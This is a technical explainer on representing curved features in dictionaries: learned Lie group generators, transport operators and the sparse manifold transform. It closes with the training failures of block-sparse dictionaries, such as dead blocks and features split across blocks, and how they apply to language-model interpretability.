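A dictionary can also represent a curved feature by the transformations that move one of its points to another. For the weekday circle, the designs described so far store either points on the circle or directions that span it. A transformation model instead stores a rotation. Rotating by one seventh of a full turn takes Monday to Tuesday and Saturday to Sunday.

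### A rotation and its generator

Any rotation consists of many tiny ones, so it is enough to know in which direction each point starts to move. When the plane turns counterclockwise, the point $(a, b)$ starts to move in the direction $(-b, a)$. The matrix that produces this direction is the generator of the rotation:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}.$$

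To turn a point by an angle $\theta$, divide the angle into $N$ steps and apply $I + \tfrac{\theta}{N}G$ each time. For a quarter turn of $(1, 0)$, a single step gives $(1, 1.57)$, which lies at only 57.5 degrees and is 1.86 times too long. Ten steps reach 89.3 degrees with a length of 1.13. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the matrix exponential

$$\exp(\theta G) = I + \theta G + \frac{\theta^2 G^2}{2!} + \frac{\theta^3 G^3}{3!} + \dots$$

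Since $G^2 = -I$, the even powers add up to $\cos\theta\, I$ and the odd ones to $\sin\theta\, G$. Therefore

$$\exp(\theta G) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

which is an exact rotation by $\theta$.

The rotations of the plane form a Lie group, a family of smoothly varying transformations that one can combine and undo. Other generators give other families, such as scaling, which the identity matrix generates. Adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries of $G$ gives a spiral on which each turn multiplies a point's distance from the origin by 1.87.

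### Learning a generator from small changes

Rao and Ruderman (1999), in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, learned generators from pairs of images taken before and after a small change. They found the full exponential hard to learn with because the search had many local minima, so they kept only its first step:

$$x_1 - x_0 \approx c\, G x_0.$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two images, and $c$ is the size of the change. Training alternates between estimating $c$ for each pair and slowly adjusting $G$.

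In one experiment, they learned a matrix from 50,000 pairs of random 20-pixel strips that differed by a half-pixel shift. The matrix applied the same local operation at every pixel, as a shift should. Used in the full exponential, it could shift an image by more than 13 pixels, although images with fine detail showed some artifacts. From pairs of small square images that differed by a rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), they learned a generator that could turn an image by up to 180 degrees in either direction. A transformation model can extrapolate far beyond the changes in its training data.

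### The transport-operator model

Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, trained with the full exponential and a whole dictionary of generators $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$, which they call transport operators. One point leads to another through

$$x_1 = \exp\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \Psi_m\Big)\, x_0 + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficients $c_m$ are the code, and only a few should be nonzero for any pair. Training minimizes

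$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x_1 - \exp\Big(\sum_m c_m \Psi_m\Big) x_0\Big\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_m \|\Psi_m\|_F^2 + \zeta \|c\|_1.$$

The last term encourages sparsity, as in a standard SAE. The middle term prevents training from shrinking the coefficients by enlarging the generators, and also drives unused generators to zero.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick two related points, such as patches from neighboring video frames.
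2. Hold the generators fixed and search for the coefficients that minimize $E$, starting from zero.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and adjust the generators by a small gradient step.
4. Delete any generator that has shrunk almost to zero.

Culpepper and Olshausen fitted nine generators, enough to produce any linear motion in three dimensions, to pairs of nearby points on a sphere. Six disappeared during fitting, and the paths of the remaining three traced out the sphere. The method also recovered a torus. It could only piece together local approximations of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, because no generators of this kind capture the whole surface.

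They then trained 16 generators on 11-by-11-pixel patches from film taken by a moving camera. The largest generator learned to shift a patch in the camera's main direction of motion. When they continued the inferred motion five frames ahead, the predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 7, compared with 5 for the first-order approximation and 1 for assuming that nothing moved.

Another experiment modelled the change from a blurred 8-by-8-pixel patch to a sharper one. Training reduced the number of generators from 100 to 16, and these reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. The coefficients came from comparing both versions of each patch, so the experiment tests how compactly the generators describe the change, not whether they can be used to predict missing detail.

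### Separating an object from its transformation

Transport operators explain how one image becomes another but not what either image contains. Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding*, added an ordinary sparse code for the content:

$$x = W R(s) W^\top \Phi \alpha + \text{noise}.$$

The sparse code $\alpha$ combines templates from the dictionary $\Phi$ into an object. The matrix $W$ selects a set of perpendicular planes, and $R(s)$ rotates the object's coordinates in each of them. The rotation angle in plane $l$ is $\omega_l^\top s$, where $\omega_l$ contains one integer for each entry of $s$.

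A single entry of $s$ can therefore rotate one plane once while rotating another ten times. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar structure in language models, which represent numbers on circles with several periods. With periods of 100 and 10, one coefficient could locate a number on both circles, while a block would need four coordinates. Their helix also has a linear part, which would not fit this model because every transformation in it eventually returns to its starting point.

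To find $\alpha$, Chau and colleagues average over all values of $s$ on a grid, weighting each by how well it explains the image. Choosing a single best value gave worse results because the search often got stuck. The grid limits the number of transformations, though. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion.

One test used ten MNIST digits, each shifted at random 6,000 times. With ten templates and two transformation parameters, the model recovered the ten digits and the two directions of movement. Its reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5, compared with 2.2 for sparse coding with the same number of templates. In another test, the digits were rotated by at most 75 degrees and rescaled, and the model still learned the full 360-degree rotation.

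The advantage was much smaller on ordinary MNIST digits with 100 templates and a weaker sparsity penalty (16.7 against 15.3). Sparse coding can make up for a missing transformation by storing a digit in several poses, much as a standard SAE covers a circle with many atoms.

When Chau and colleagues used only ten templates on ordinary MNIST, the model learned nine digits and produced "1" by squeezing a "0" horizontally. They could make it learn a separate "1" by assuming that large transformations are rare. So whether two images count as different objects or as the same object transformed depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

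### Moving one feature in a sum

Both models transform a whole image at once. In the additive mixture of manifolds, by contrast, an activation contains several features, and each should be able to move separately. The matrix exponential is linear in the point it acts on, so

$$\exp(cA)(m_1 + m_2) = \exp(cA)\,m_1 + \exp(cA)\,m_2.$$

To move a weekday without changing the month, the generator $A$ has to send the month's contribution to zero. This is easy if the two features occupy perpendicular planes. But in superposition, the other features may together span the whole activation space, in which case the only matrix that sends all of them to zero is the zero matrix, which would not move the weekday either.

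A dictionary would therefore have to separate the features before transforming them. One option is to give every unit its own template $d_g$, generator $A_g$ and strength $a_g$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g a_g \exp(t_g A_g)\, d_g.$$

This makes $t_g$ a coordinate on a curve. Chau and colleagues describe a related design for images, Gklezakos and Rao's transformational sparse coding. It combines templates that are each transformed separately, but the transformations, such as shifts and rotations, are fixed in advance.

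### Transport operators inside an autoencoder

Generators for raw images are large and have to describe complicated changes in pixels. *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space* (Connor and Rozell, 2019) therefore uses an autoencoder to compress each input to a few numbers and learns transport operators for those. To train this manifold autoencoder, the paper first trains only the autoencoder, then only the operators, and finally adjusts both together.

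For rotated MNIST digits, they trained the operators on pairs of images six degrees apart. After the second phase, the main operator could turn a digit by about 45 degrees before the digit changed into something else. After the third phase, it could turn a digit through a full circle with only small changes in appearance.

They also used recordings of a person walking, compressed from 50 measurements per frame to five. Three of the ten operators remained, and each produced a complete walking cycle with a slightly different gait. Following a straight line in the compressed space worked for a few frames, then stopped at a meaningless pose. The main operator followed the real movement for several cycles, and most of its error came from a difference in speed.

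The third phase is a problem for interpretability because it changes the encoder to suit the operators, so the encoder may have created any circle that appears in the compressed space. To show that a language model itself has a circular feature, researchers would have to find the circle without changing the activations to fit it.

*Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure* (2020) extends the idea to a VAE, using labeled examples as starting points from which the operators generate new samples.

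### Where the pairs come from

All the transport-operator models need pairs of points that lie close together on the same manifold. Many datasets, unlike video, don't naturally provide such pairs. In *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021) paired images that an existing classifier represented similarly. On photographs of faces, this produced operators that changed hair color, skin tone and smiles, without labels for those changes. The choice of classifier still influences which changes the operators can learn.

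An operator may also suit only some inputs. One of their operators increased the curve at the bottom of a digit, which worked for 3, 5 and 6 but made a 1 look like an 8. They therefore trained a second network to predict how far each operator can move a given input before a classifier's prediction changes. They tested this by training a digit classifier on ten examples per class, using the operators to create variations. Accuracy was 81.5% with no variations, 70.4% when the operators applied equally to all inputs, and 93.6% with the predicted limits. The second network was trained using class labels, which the other methods did not use.

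Suitable pairs are harder to find for language models. Consecutive words usually differ in many features at once, and two activations that are close together may differ in any of them. Researchers can write sentences that differ only in the weekday, but they have to know about the feature already.

### Local minima and computing time

Even with a good pair and the right generator, the search for coefficients can fail. Suppose numbers lie on two circles of radius 1, with periods of 10 and 100. Moving from 20 to 30 should take a step of 10. At a step of zero, the period-10 circle matches and the period-100 circle is off by 36 degrees, so the squared error is only 0.38. The error is 4.10 at a step of 5, halfway to the right answer. A search that starts at zero therefore stops at a step of about 0.09.

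Rao and Ruderman ran the search from several starting values and kept the best result. *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations* (2010) points out that the number of starting values needed grows exponentially with the number of transformations. Culpepper and Olshausen instead blurred both images, found the best coefficients, and used them as the starting point for less blurred versions. In the number example, this is like matching the period-100 circle before adding the other circle. It is unclear how to blur an activation, though, because its entries have no spatial order.

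The search is also slow, since every step requires a matrix exponential and its gradient. Connor and colleagues reduced the time for 100 pairs from 101 seconds to 1.67 with a method better suited to graphics processors. Ancelin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MANGO*, removed the search altogether. They choose the transformations in advance, apply each one by a known amount, and give each operator its own group of latent coordinates. These are the training times in seconds for a batch of 64 images:

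| Latent dimension | Manifold autoencoder | MANGO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 72.5 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 319.5 | 0.20 |

If the manifold autoencoder's time kept growing with the square of the dimension, one batch at Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would take nearly four days. Connor and colleagues' faster search suggests that this baseline could be sped up. But MANGO's solution doesn't help with unknown features, because it requires someone to apply each transformation by a known amount.

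Storage is easier to reduce. A full generator for 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries, but the generator of a rotation in a single plane can be stored as two vectors, $u$ and $v$, with $A = vu^\top - uv^\top$. Its exponential has a closed form that uses only a sine and a cosine.

### When the order matters

The result of rotating a sphere can depend on the order of the rotations. A quarter turn around the third axis followed by one around the first moves the point $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 1)$, while the opposite order moves it to $(0, 1, 0)$. Putting both generators into one exponential, as the transport-operator model does, moves it to $(0.20, 0.56, 0.80)$. The two coefficients are the same in all three cases, so the effect of either coefficient can't be described without the other.

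*MapFormer* (2025) explains that the exponential of a sum of generators equals the product of their exponentials when the generators commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Chau and colleagues' model allows only commuting transformations, and MANGO's operators commute because they act on separate coordinates, so both designs exclude general rotations in three dimensions. Culpepper and Olshausen proposed applying one exponential after another, but left that for later work.

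Language models may have features of this kind. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 2 arranges stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky. The prompts named the objects without giving coordinates. Three rotation generators could describe movement over such a sphere, but they would not commute.

### Little work on language models so far

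As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a dictionary of learned generators for language-model activations. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) has a similar name but describes linear maps that predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the most similar method, which also learns from pairs but represents each change as a vector to add. On a circle, a fixed vector works for only one step. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Tuesday gives a point 0.75 away from Wednesday, whereas repeating the rotation gives Wednesday exactly.

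Some steering methods follow curves. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes Spherical Steering, which rotates activations to keep their length constant. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the weekday and month manifolds and finds that distances along them correlate strongly with distances between the model's output distributions. Neither method learns a dictionary of transformations.

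Other work builds in known symmetries or studies very small models. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an SAE a finite set of transformations in advance. On artificial data with many features, this SAE recovered the features better than ordinary SAEs did, but reconstructed the data less accurately. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) uses Lie groups to generate training data, but its transformers have only two layers and 64 dimensions.

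A rotation might also fit real features poorly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the weekday and month circles look considerably distorted in three dimensions. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring weekdays, so a constant turn of 51.4 degrees would be off by up to 8.6 degrees in one step.

Even a rotation that fits well may not be what the model computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This contradicts the common account, repeated in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, that models answer weekday questions by rotating the weekday circle. A generator fitted to the month circle could take August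 to February correctly and still fail to describe this calculation. Circles might still be involved, because the model represents the numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adding a number amounts to rotating each circle by its own angle.

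## How does the sparse manifold transform join sparse coding to manifold embedding?

Transport operators learn how one point moves to another. The sparse manifold transform (SMT) also learns from movement, but it keeps an ordinary dictionary of atoms and works out how those atoms are arranged. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) builds it from two older methods. Sparse coding picks out the atoms in an image patch, such as short edges, but its atoms have no order, so the code doesn't indicate that two atoms are almost the same edge. Manifold embedding gives similar data points nearby coordinates, but classical versions treat each data point as a single position on one manifold, which doesn't fit an image patch with several moving edges.

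### Atoms as landmarks

Locally linear embedding, a manifold-learning algorithm, writes each data point as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbors. It then finds low-dimensional coordinates in which the same weights reconstruct each point from those neighbors. The weights are a sparse code, with the whole dataset as the dictionary. Later versions replaced the dataset with a smaller set of representative points, called landmarks. Chen and colleagues used the atoms of a sparse-coding dictionary as the landmarks.

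Most atoms learned from natural images are small edge patterns. Each has a horizontal and a vertical position, an orientation and a scale, so it is a point on a four-dimensional manifold of possible edges. An edge that falls between atoms activates several neighboring ones, and their coefficients indicate where it lies. A patch with three edges might have eight active atoms in three clusters. This interpolation is close to linear only if the atoms are closely spaced on the manifold. Chen and colleagues used 10 to 20 times as many atoms as dimensions and allowed only non-negative coefficients, as in a standard SAE.

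### Finding the straightest path

The method has three steps:

1. Learn a dictionary and compute the sparse code $z_t$ of every frame in a video.
2. Find a matrix $P$ for which the embedded codes $P z_t$ move as straight as possible over time.
3. Use column $j$ of $P$ as the coordinates of atom $j$.

Over a few frames, most things move at a nearly constant speed, so each embedded code should lie midway between the one before and the one after. With $u_t = z_t - \tfrac{1}{2}z_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}z_{t+1}$, the objective over $T$ frames is

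$$\min_P \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|P u_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P V P^\top = I.$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the codes, computed in the example below without subtracting the mean. Without the constraint, $P = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The constraint gives every coordinate the same variance and keeps different coordinates uncorrelated.

To solve this, let $C$ be the average of $u_t u_t^\top$ and write $P = QV^{-1/2}$. The problem becomes

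$$\min_Q \mathrm{tr}(Q H Q^\top) \quad \text{subject to} \quad QQ^\top = I, \qquad H = V^{-1/2} C V^{-1/2}.$$

The best rows of $Q$ are the eigenvectors of $H$ with the smallest eigenvalues. This step therefore has no poor local minima, whereas the search for transport-operator coefficients often gets stuck in them.

### A ring of eight atoms

Suppose eight atoms tile a circle, and a feature moves to the next atom at every step, so that one latent is active at a time. Each row of $P$ assigns a number to every atom. The objective measures how far each atom's number is from the average of its two neighbors'. Because rotating the ring by one atom leaves the objective unchanged, the eigenvectors are waves, $\cos(45^\circ m j)$ and $\sin(45^\circ m j)$ for atom $j$, with eigenvalue $(1 - \cos 45^\circ m)^2$.

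| Waves around the ring ($m$) | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 |

The eigenvector with $m = 0$ gives every atom the same number, so it doesn't distinguish their positions. The two eigenvectors with $m = 1$ place atom $j$ at $\sqrt{2}\,(\cos 45^\circ j, \sin 45^\circ j)$, so the atoms lie on a circle. Points between atoms also land between them in the embedding. For example, a code of 0.75 on atom 0 and 0.25 on atom 1 lands at 10.8 degrees, close to 11.25 degrees, which is a quarter of the way from atom 0 to atom 1.

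The calculation doesn't use the directions of the atoms, so it would find the same circle if they pointed in unrelated directions. It does depend on the order of the codes. Shuffling the frames at random gives the other seven eigenvectors the same eigenvalue, 1.5, so the calculation no longer singles out the circle.

### Several points at once

Two coordinates are enough to identify one point on the ring, but not two points at once. Atoms 0 and 4 lie opposite each other, as do atoms 2 and 6, so the coordinates of both pairs sum to zero. Adding the waves with $m = 2$ distinguishes the pairs, since one of the new coordinates sums to $2\sqrt{2}$ for the first pair and $-2\sqrt{2}$ for the second.

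Chen and colleagues therefore keep more coordinates than the manifold's shape requires. In a test with 300 landmarks on a disk, two coordinates located a single point, while 21 were enough to recover four points at once, apart from small shifts. To get from an embedding $y$ back to a code, they solve

$$\min_{z \ge 0} \|y - Pz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|p_j\|_2\, z_j,$$

where $p_j$ is column $j$ of $P$. Sparsity makes this possible even though $P$ has far fewer rows than columns.

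Chen and colleagues designed the 2018 version of the SMT for several points at once and expected it to work on several manifolds too. Bhalla and colleagues are therefore too strict in listing the SMT among methods that assign each observation to a single manifold, which they argue don't carry over unchanged to sums of manifolds. Because $P$ is linear, the embedding of a sum of codes is the sum of their embeddings. If two features move independently around separate rings at different speeds, each ring gets its own coordinates, but at equal speeds their eigenvalues coincide and the solution can mix the rings.

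### Natural video

The main experiment used about 53 minutes of video from a head-mounted camera on a college campus. Chen and colleagues cut out patches of 20 by 20 pixels, learned 4,000 atoms, and embedded the codes in 200 dimensions. Individual latent values jumped from frame to frame, but the embedded codes changed smoothly. Heavy blurring over time would also produce smooth codes, so to check for lost detail, the researchers inverted the embedding and decoded the recovered codes into images. The example frames resemble the originals, so the embedding kept much of the detail.

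*The Sparse Manifold Transform* also tested whether the embedding places similar atoms near each other. For the 500 atoms that best fit a simple edge description, it compared the nine nearest neighbors in the embedding with the nine nearest in pixel space. The neighbors in the embedding were more similar in length and orientation.

SMTs can be stacked, with the output of one used as the input of the next. Atoms in the second layer were often curves, corners or textures. In a three-layer stack, averaging two third-layer atoms and decoding the result moved a shape to an intermediate position, whereas averaging the two images directly only superimposes them. These examples were selected, so they show what stacking can do but not how reliably it works.

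### Similarity without time

A later version, from Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, doesn't need video. It takes any pairs $(i, j)$ of similar inputs and minimizes

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \|P z_i - P z_j\|_2^2$$

under the same constraint. The pairs can be neighbors in time, patches from the same image, or points that lie close together in the original space.

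In one demonstration, the data form two intertwined spirals in a plane. Some of the learned coordinates are constant along each spiral and identify which one a point is on, while others change steadily along it and give the point's position. A dictionary for manifolds also has to recover which manifold a point is on and where on that manifold it lies.

The method can work even when the pairs are quite unreliable. On the ring of eight, suppose only a tenth of the pairs are neighboring atoms and the rest are random. The waves with $m = 1$ then have an eigenvalue of 1.86, compared with at least 2.00 for the other non-constant waves. The circle is still the best solution, but finding it takes more data because the gap between the eigenvalues is small.

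For image classification, the 2022 version embedded patches of 6 by 6 pixels, combined them into one vector per image, and gave each test image the label of the most similar training images. It reached 99.3% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes, Chen and colleagues compared it with SimCLR and VICReg, two methods for training deep networks without labels. Both rely on altered copies of the training images:

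| Dataset | Color changes in training | SMT | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 81.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Grayscale copies | 83.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full set | not tested | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 53.2% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Grayscale copies | 57.0% | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Full set | not tested | 63.7% | 65.4% |

These were good results in 2022 for a two-layer model solved in a single pass, but the deep networks were clearly ahead once they could use all their usual color changes. Accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the coordinates follow real manifolds. A more relevant result is that accuracy fell significantly when Chen and colleagues replaced the embedding with dimension reduction that ignores which patches are neighbors.

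### From tiled latents to coordinates

The SMT suggests that an SAE tiling a manifold with many latents can be the first stage of a method whose second stage recovers the manifold's shape, so tiling isn't necessarily a failure. Grouping latents by when they fire can show which ones belong to the same manifold, and an SMT would also show where they lie on it.

For example, Bhalla and colleagues found decade and last-digit latents for years in Llama. If every active latent has a value of 1, a row of $P$ could give the latent for the 1980s a weight of 1980 and the latent for a final 7 a weight of 7, so the coordinate for the year 1987 would be 1987. This coordinate moves in a straight line along a run of consecutive years, so the objective would favor it.

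*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar combination of many detectors and few dimensions in a language model that keeps track of the number of characters in a line. Each of the model's sparse features responds to a range of counts. Researchers also trained 150 linear probes, one for each count, and six dimensions captured 82% of the variance in the probes' weights. A probe's response falls as the count moves away from its own, then partly recovers. The ring of eight does the same if $P$ keeps the waves with $m = 1$ and $m = 2$. The dot products of an atom's coordinates with those of the atoms 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees away are 4.0, 1.4, −2.0, −1.4 and 0. The recovery comes from squeezing the ring into four dimensions and doesn't mean that opposite atoms are related.

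But an embedding can't restore features that the dictionary never learned. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by tiling a circle with more latents, and warns that this may leave fewer latents for rare features. The video dictionary could use its 4,000 atoms mainly for one manifold of edges, whereas an SAE has to divide its latents among many features, so some curves may have too few landmarks for accurate interpolation.

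### What carries over to text

An edge in a video usually moves only slightly between frames. It is doubtful that a language model's features move along their manifolds in this way from token to token, because the word after "Monday" is rarely "Tuesday".

Whole activations do follow somewhat regular paths. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the angle between one step $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ and the next:

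$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|_2\,\|v_k\|_2}\right).$$

A straight path has an angle of 0, and independent random points in many dimensions give about 120 degrees. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses shuffled text as a control and concludes that Gemma-2-27B straightens the path of natural text. This is encouraging for the SMT, but a straighter overall path could come from slowly changing features such as topic, so it doesn't imply that the representation of a weekday or a color moves smoothly.

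Some newer SAEs use the order of tokens to find slow features. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary SAEs miss how meaning develops smoothly over a text. They changed the training to take adjacent tokens into account, and report smoother, more coherent concepts with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Priors in Time* (2025) criticizes standard SAEs for treating latents as independent across tokens. Its alternative splits an activation into a part predictable from context and a new part. Both designs use the idea of slowness, but neither learns a map that arranges latents on a curve.

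Co-occurrence is probably a better source of similarity for text. Chen and colleagues (2022) trained an SMT this way on Wikipedia text, with one latent per word and words in the same window as pairs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of data can produce circles. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so the co-occurrence table has the same symmetry as the ring of eight. Its eigenvectors are again waves, and the main pair places the months on a circle. The paper's predictions matched both word embeddings (one learned vector per word) and the internal representations of language models.

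The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, as long as the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions, because many other words vary with the season and connect the months indirectly. Latents for different weekdays might likewise be arranged by the contexts they share, even if they never fire close together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere.

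None of these works applies an SMT to the latents of a language-model SAE. The 2022 version handled 65,536 atoms, twice as many as the Llama SAE in which Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds, so size is not the obstacle. A more likely problem is that the smoothest patterns across a whole dictionary would reflect topic, language or writing style, and the weekday circle might appear only after hundreds of other coordinates. Grouping the latents first and embedding each group separately could avoid this.

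### Feature fields

Olshausen, who worked on both versions of the SMT, later took up a related idea with Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. A feature field is a feature whose value is a whole function on a manifold, such as a probability for every possible month. An ordinary linear probe uses one vector to read out one number. A linear field probe has a vector $w(\theta)$ for every position $\theta$ and reads out the function

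$$f(\theta) = w(\theta)^\top x.$$

Yocum and colleagues proved that the shape traced by $w(\theta)$ determines which functions the activation can represent linearly. If $w(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, for example, every function it can represent has one peak with a trough opposite it. This probe can represent "probably January" but not "either January or July", which has two peaks. Adding $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ to $w(\theta)$ lets it represent two peaks, just as the extra waves let an SMT represent two points on a ring.

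*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applied field probes to a language model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution. The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish nine means between 300 and 700, and found that the probes represented the curve of estimates very well. According to the LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, such probes should separate the values at all layers, their directions should change smoothly with the value, interpolating between two probes should work for values in between, and each probe should transfer only to nearby values. These properties are useful tests for any proposed curve, but the researchers had to choose the variable and label its values beforehand, which an SMT doesn't require.

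## What goes wrong in training, and how far do these dictionaries scale?

A dictionary with 8,192 blocks and 16 active at a time has about $2 \times 10^{49}$ possible sets of active blocks. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so training has to learn the dictionary using approximate selections.

### Keeping blocks in use

A block learns from the reconstruction error only on inputs where it is active. If its norm is too small to win selection early in training, it may stay unused, or dead. Fel and colleagues describe three practical measures:

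- The vanilla encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, scaled so that the norms of the codes have a realistic size. This prevents most dead blocks.
- The auxiliary loss, which trains the $k$ blocks ranked just below the selected ones, has a weight of $1/k$.
- In the Grassmannian featurizer, each training step slightly disturbs the right angles between a block's atoms. Because this drift is slow, restoring the angles every 20 steps is enough.

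With 16 active blocks, the main and auxiliary losses together train at most 32 of 8,192 blocks on any one patch. Neither loss trains a block that ranks near the bottom on every patch. Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the auxiliary loss instead trains individual coordinates that have been inactive for the last 100 training steps in GPT-2, or 1,000 in Mistral-7B. Dead blocks seem manageable, since Jerpelea and Ananthram had only one in a dictionary of 8,192.

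A different weakness of the usual loss is that it treats errors in all directions as equally serious, although the network may ignore some of them. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tests a loss that weights each error by its estimated effect on the robot's actions. For an error $e$, the weighted loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e^\top g_n)^2,$$

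where each $g_n$ is the gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the activation. Blocks trained this way reconstructed activations less accurately but preserved the action probabilities better. They were not consistently better for steering. In new scenes, they reproduced 88.3% of the effect of replacing image tokens, compared with 84.6% for ordinary blocks, but only 83.9% against 99.7% for the target position.

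### Features that split over two blocks

Keeping blocks active doesn't ensure that each one learns a whole feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian dictionaries on the same artificial data, changing only the random seed, and counted how many blocks it took to explain 80% of each feature's variance. The count was always one, two, or more than eight, and they treated more than eight as a failure. One block was almost always enough for line segments, spheres, helices and tori. Results for the other shapes, which include circles, disks and Swiss rolls, varied from seed to seed, but every feature fit into one block in at least one of the ten runs.

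Features split with 512, 256 and 128 blocks for 128 features, so a shortage of blocks doesn't explain the splits. With 128 blocks, a feature that takes two leaves another without a block of its own. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. Each sample contained four features, and with eight active blocks, every feature was split across multiple blocks. This is worrying for real networks, where nobody knows how many features are active and the number probably varies between inputs.

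When a feature is split across two blocks, the blocks tend to hold nearly perpendicular parts of it, whereas SAE atoms often cover different regions. Suppose one block has the horizontal axis of a circle of radius 1 and another has the vertical axis. If only the better-fitting block fires at each point, the average squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.18$. If both fire, they reconstruct the circle perfectly but take up two of the four active places, so another feature may drop out. A single block with both axes reconstructs the circle perfectly using only one place, so the loss favors keeping the circle whole.

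Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began responding to the feature around the third epoch. The overlap between their subspaces rose to about 0.3, on a scale where identical blocks would score 3, then fell until the subspaces were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram tentatively suggest that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest directions, and that each then learns only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. Once the blocks have separated, removing either would raise the loss. In the circle example, the error would rise from 0.18 to 0.5.

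They say they don't fully understand the process, in particular why the two blocks rarely fire together. Each block covers only part of the feature's directions, so firing both would give the best reconstruction. Neither the auxiliary loss nor gradually changing $k$ during training contributed much to the splits.

### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram designed Tournament Top-K to prevent such splits. In full, the rule works as follows:

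1. Train with the ordinary rule for about 16 epochs, so that blocks can begin to specialize.
2. For each input, go through the blocks from the largest norm down. If a block's overlap with an already accepted block is above 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted one. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever passes 0.5, the one with more wins takes the feature permanently. The rule then skips the other whenever the two compete.

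The overlap counts only directions that the blocks use. The rule needs two thresholds because many blocks overlap early in training and later settle on different features on their own. Early on, these pairs look the same as pairs that will split a feature, so a permanent decision made then would often be wrong.

At the lower threshold, when two blocks share a feature, the one that is accepted can change from input to input, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. This pushes their overlap past 0.5, and one of them wins the competition. Unrelated blocks stop competing and continue to develop separately.

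On data where features tend to occur together, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The average recovery score of ordinary blocks on this data, a different measure, was also 0.77.) But the benchmark suits the rule because its features lie in randomly oriented subspaces, which rarely overlap much. Distinct features in a real network may overlap more, like hue and texture in the earlier example, and Jerpelea and Ananthram do not report testing the rule on a real network.

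### Four attempts to mix block sizes

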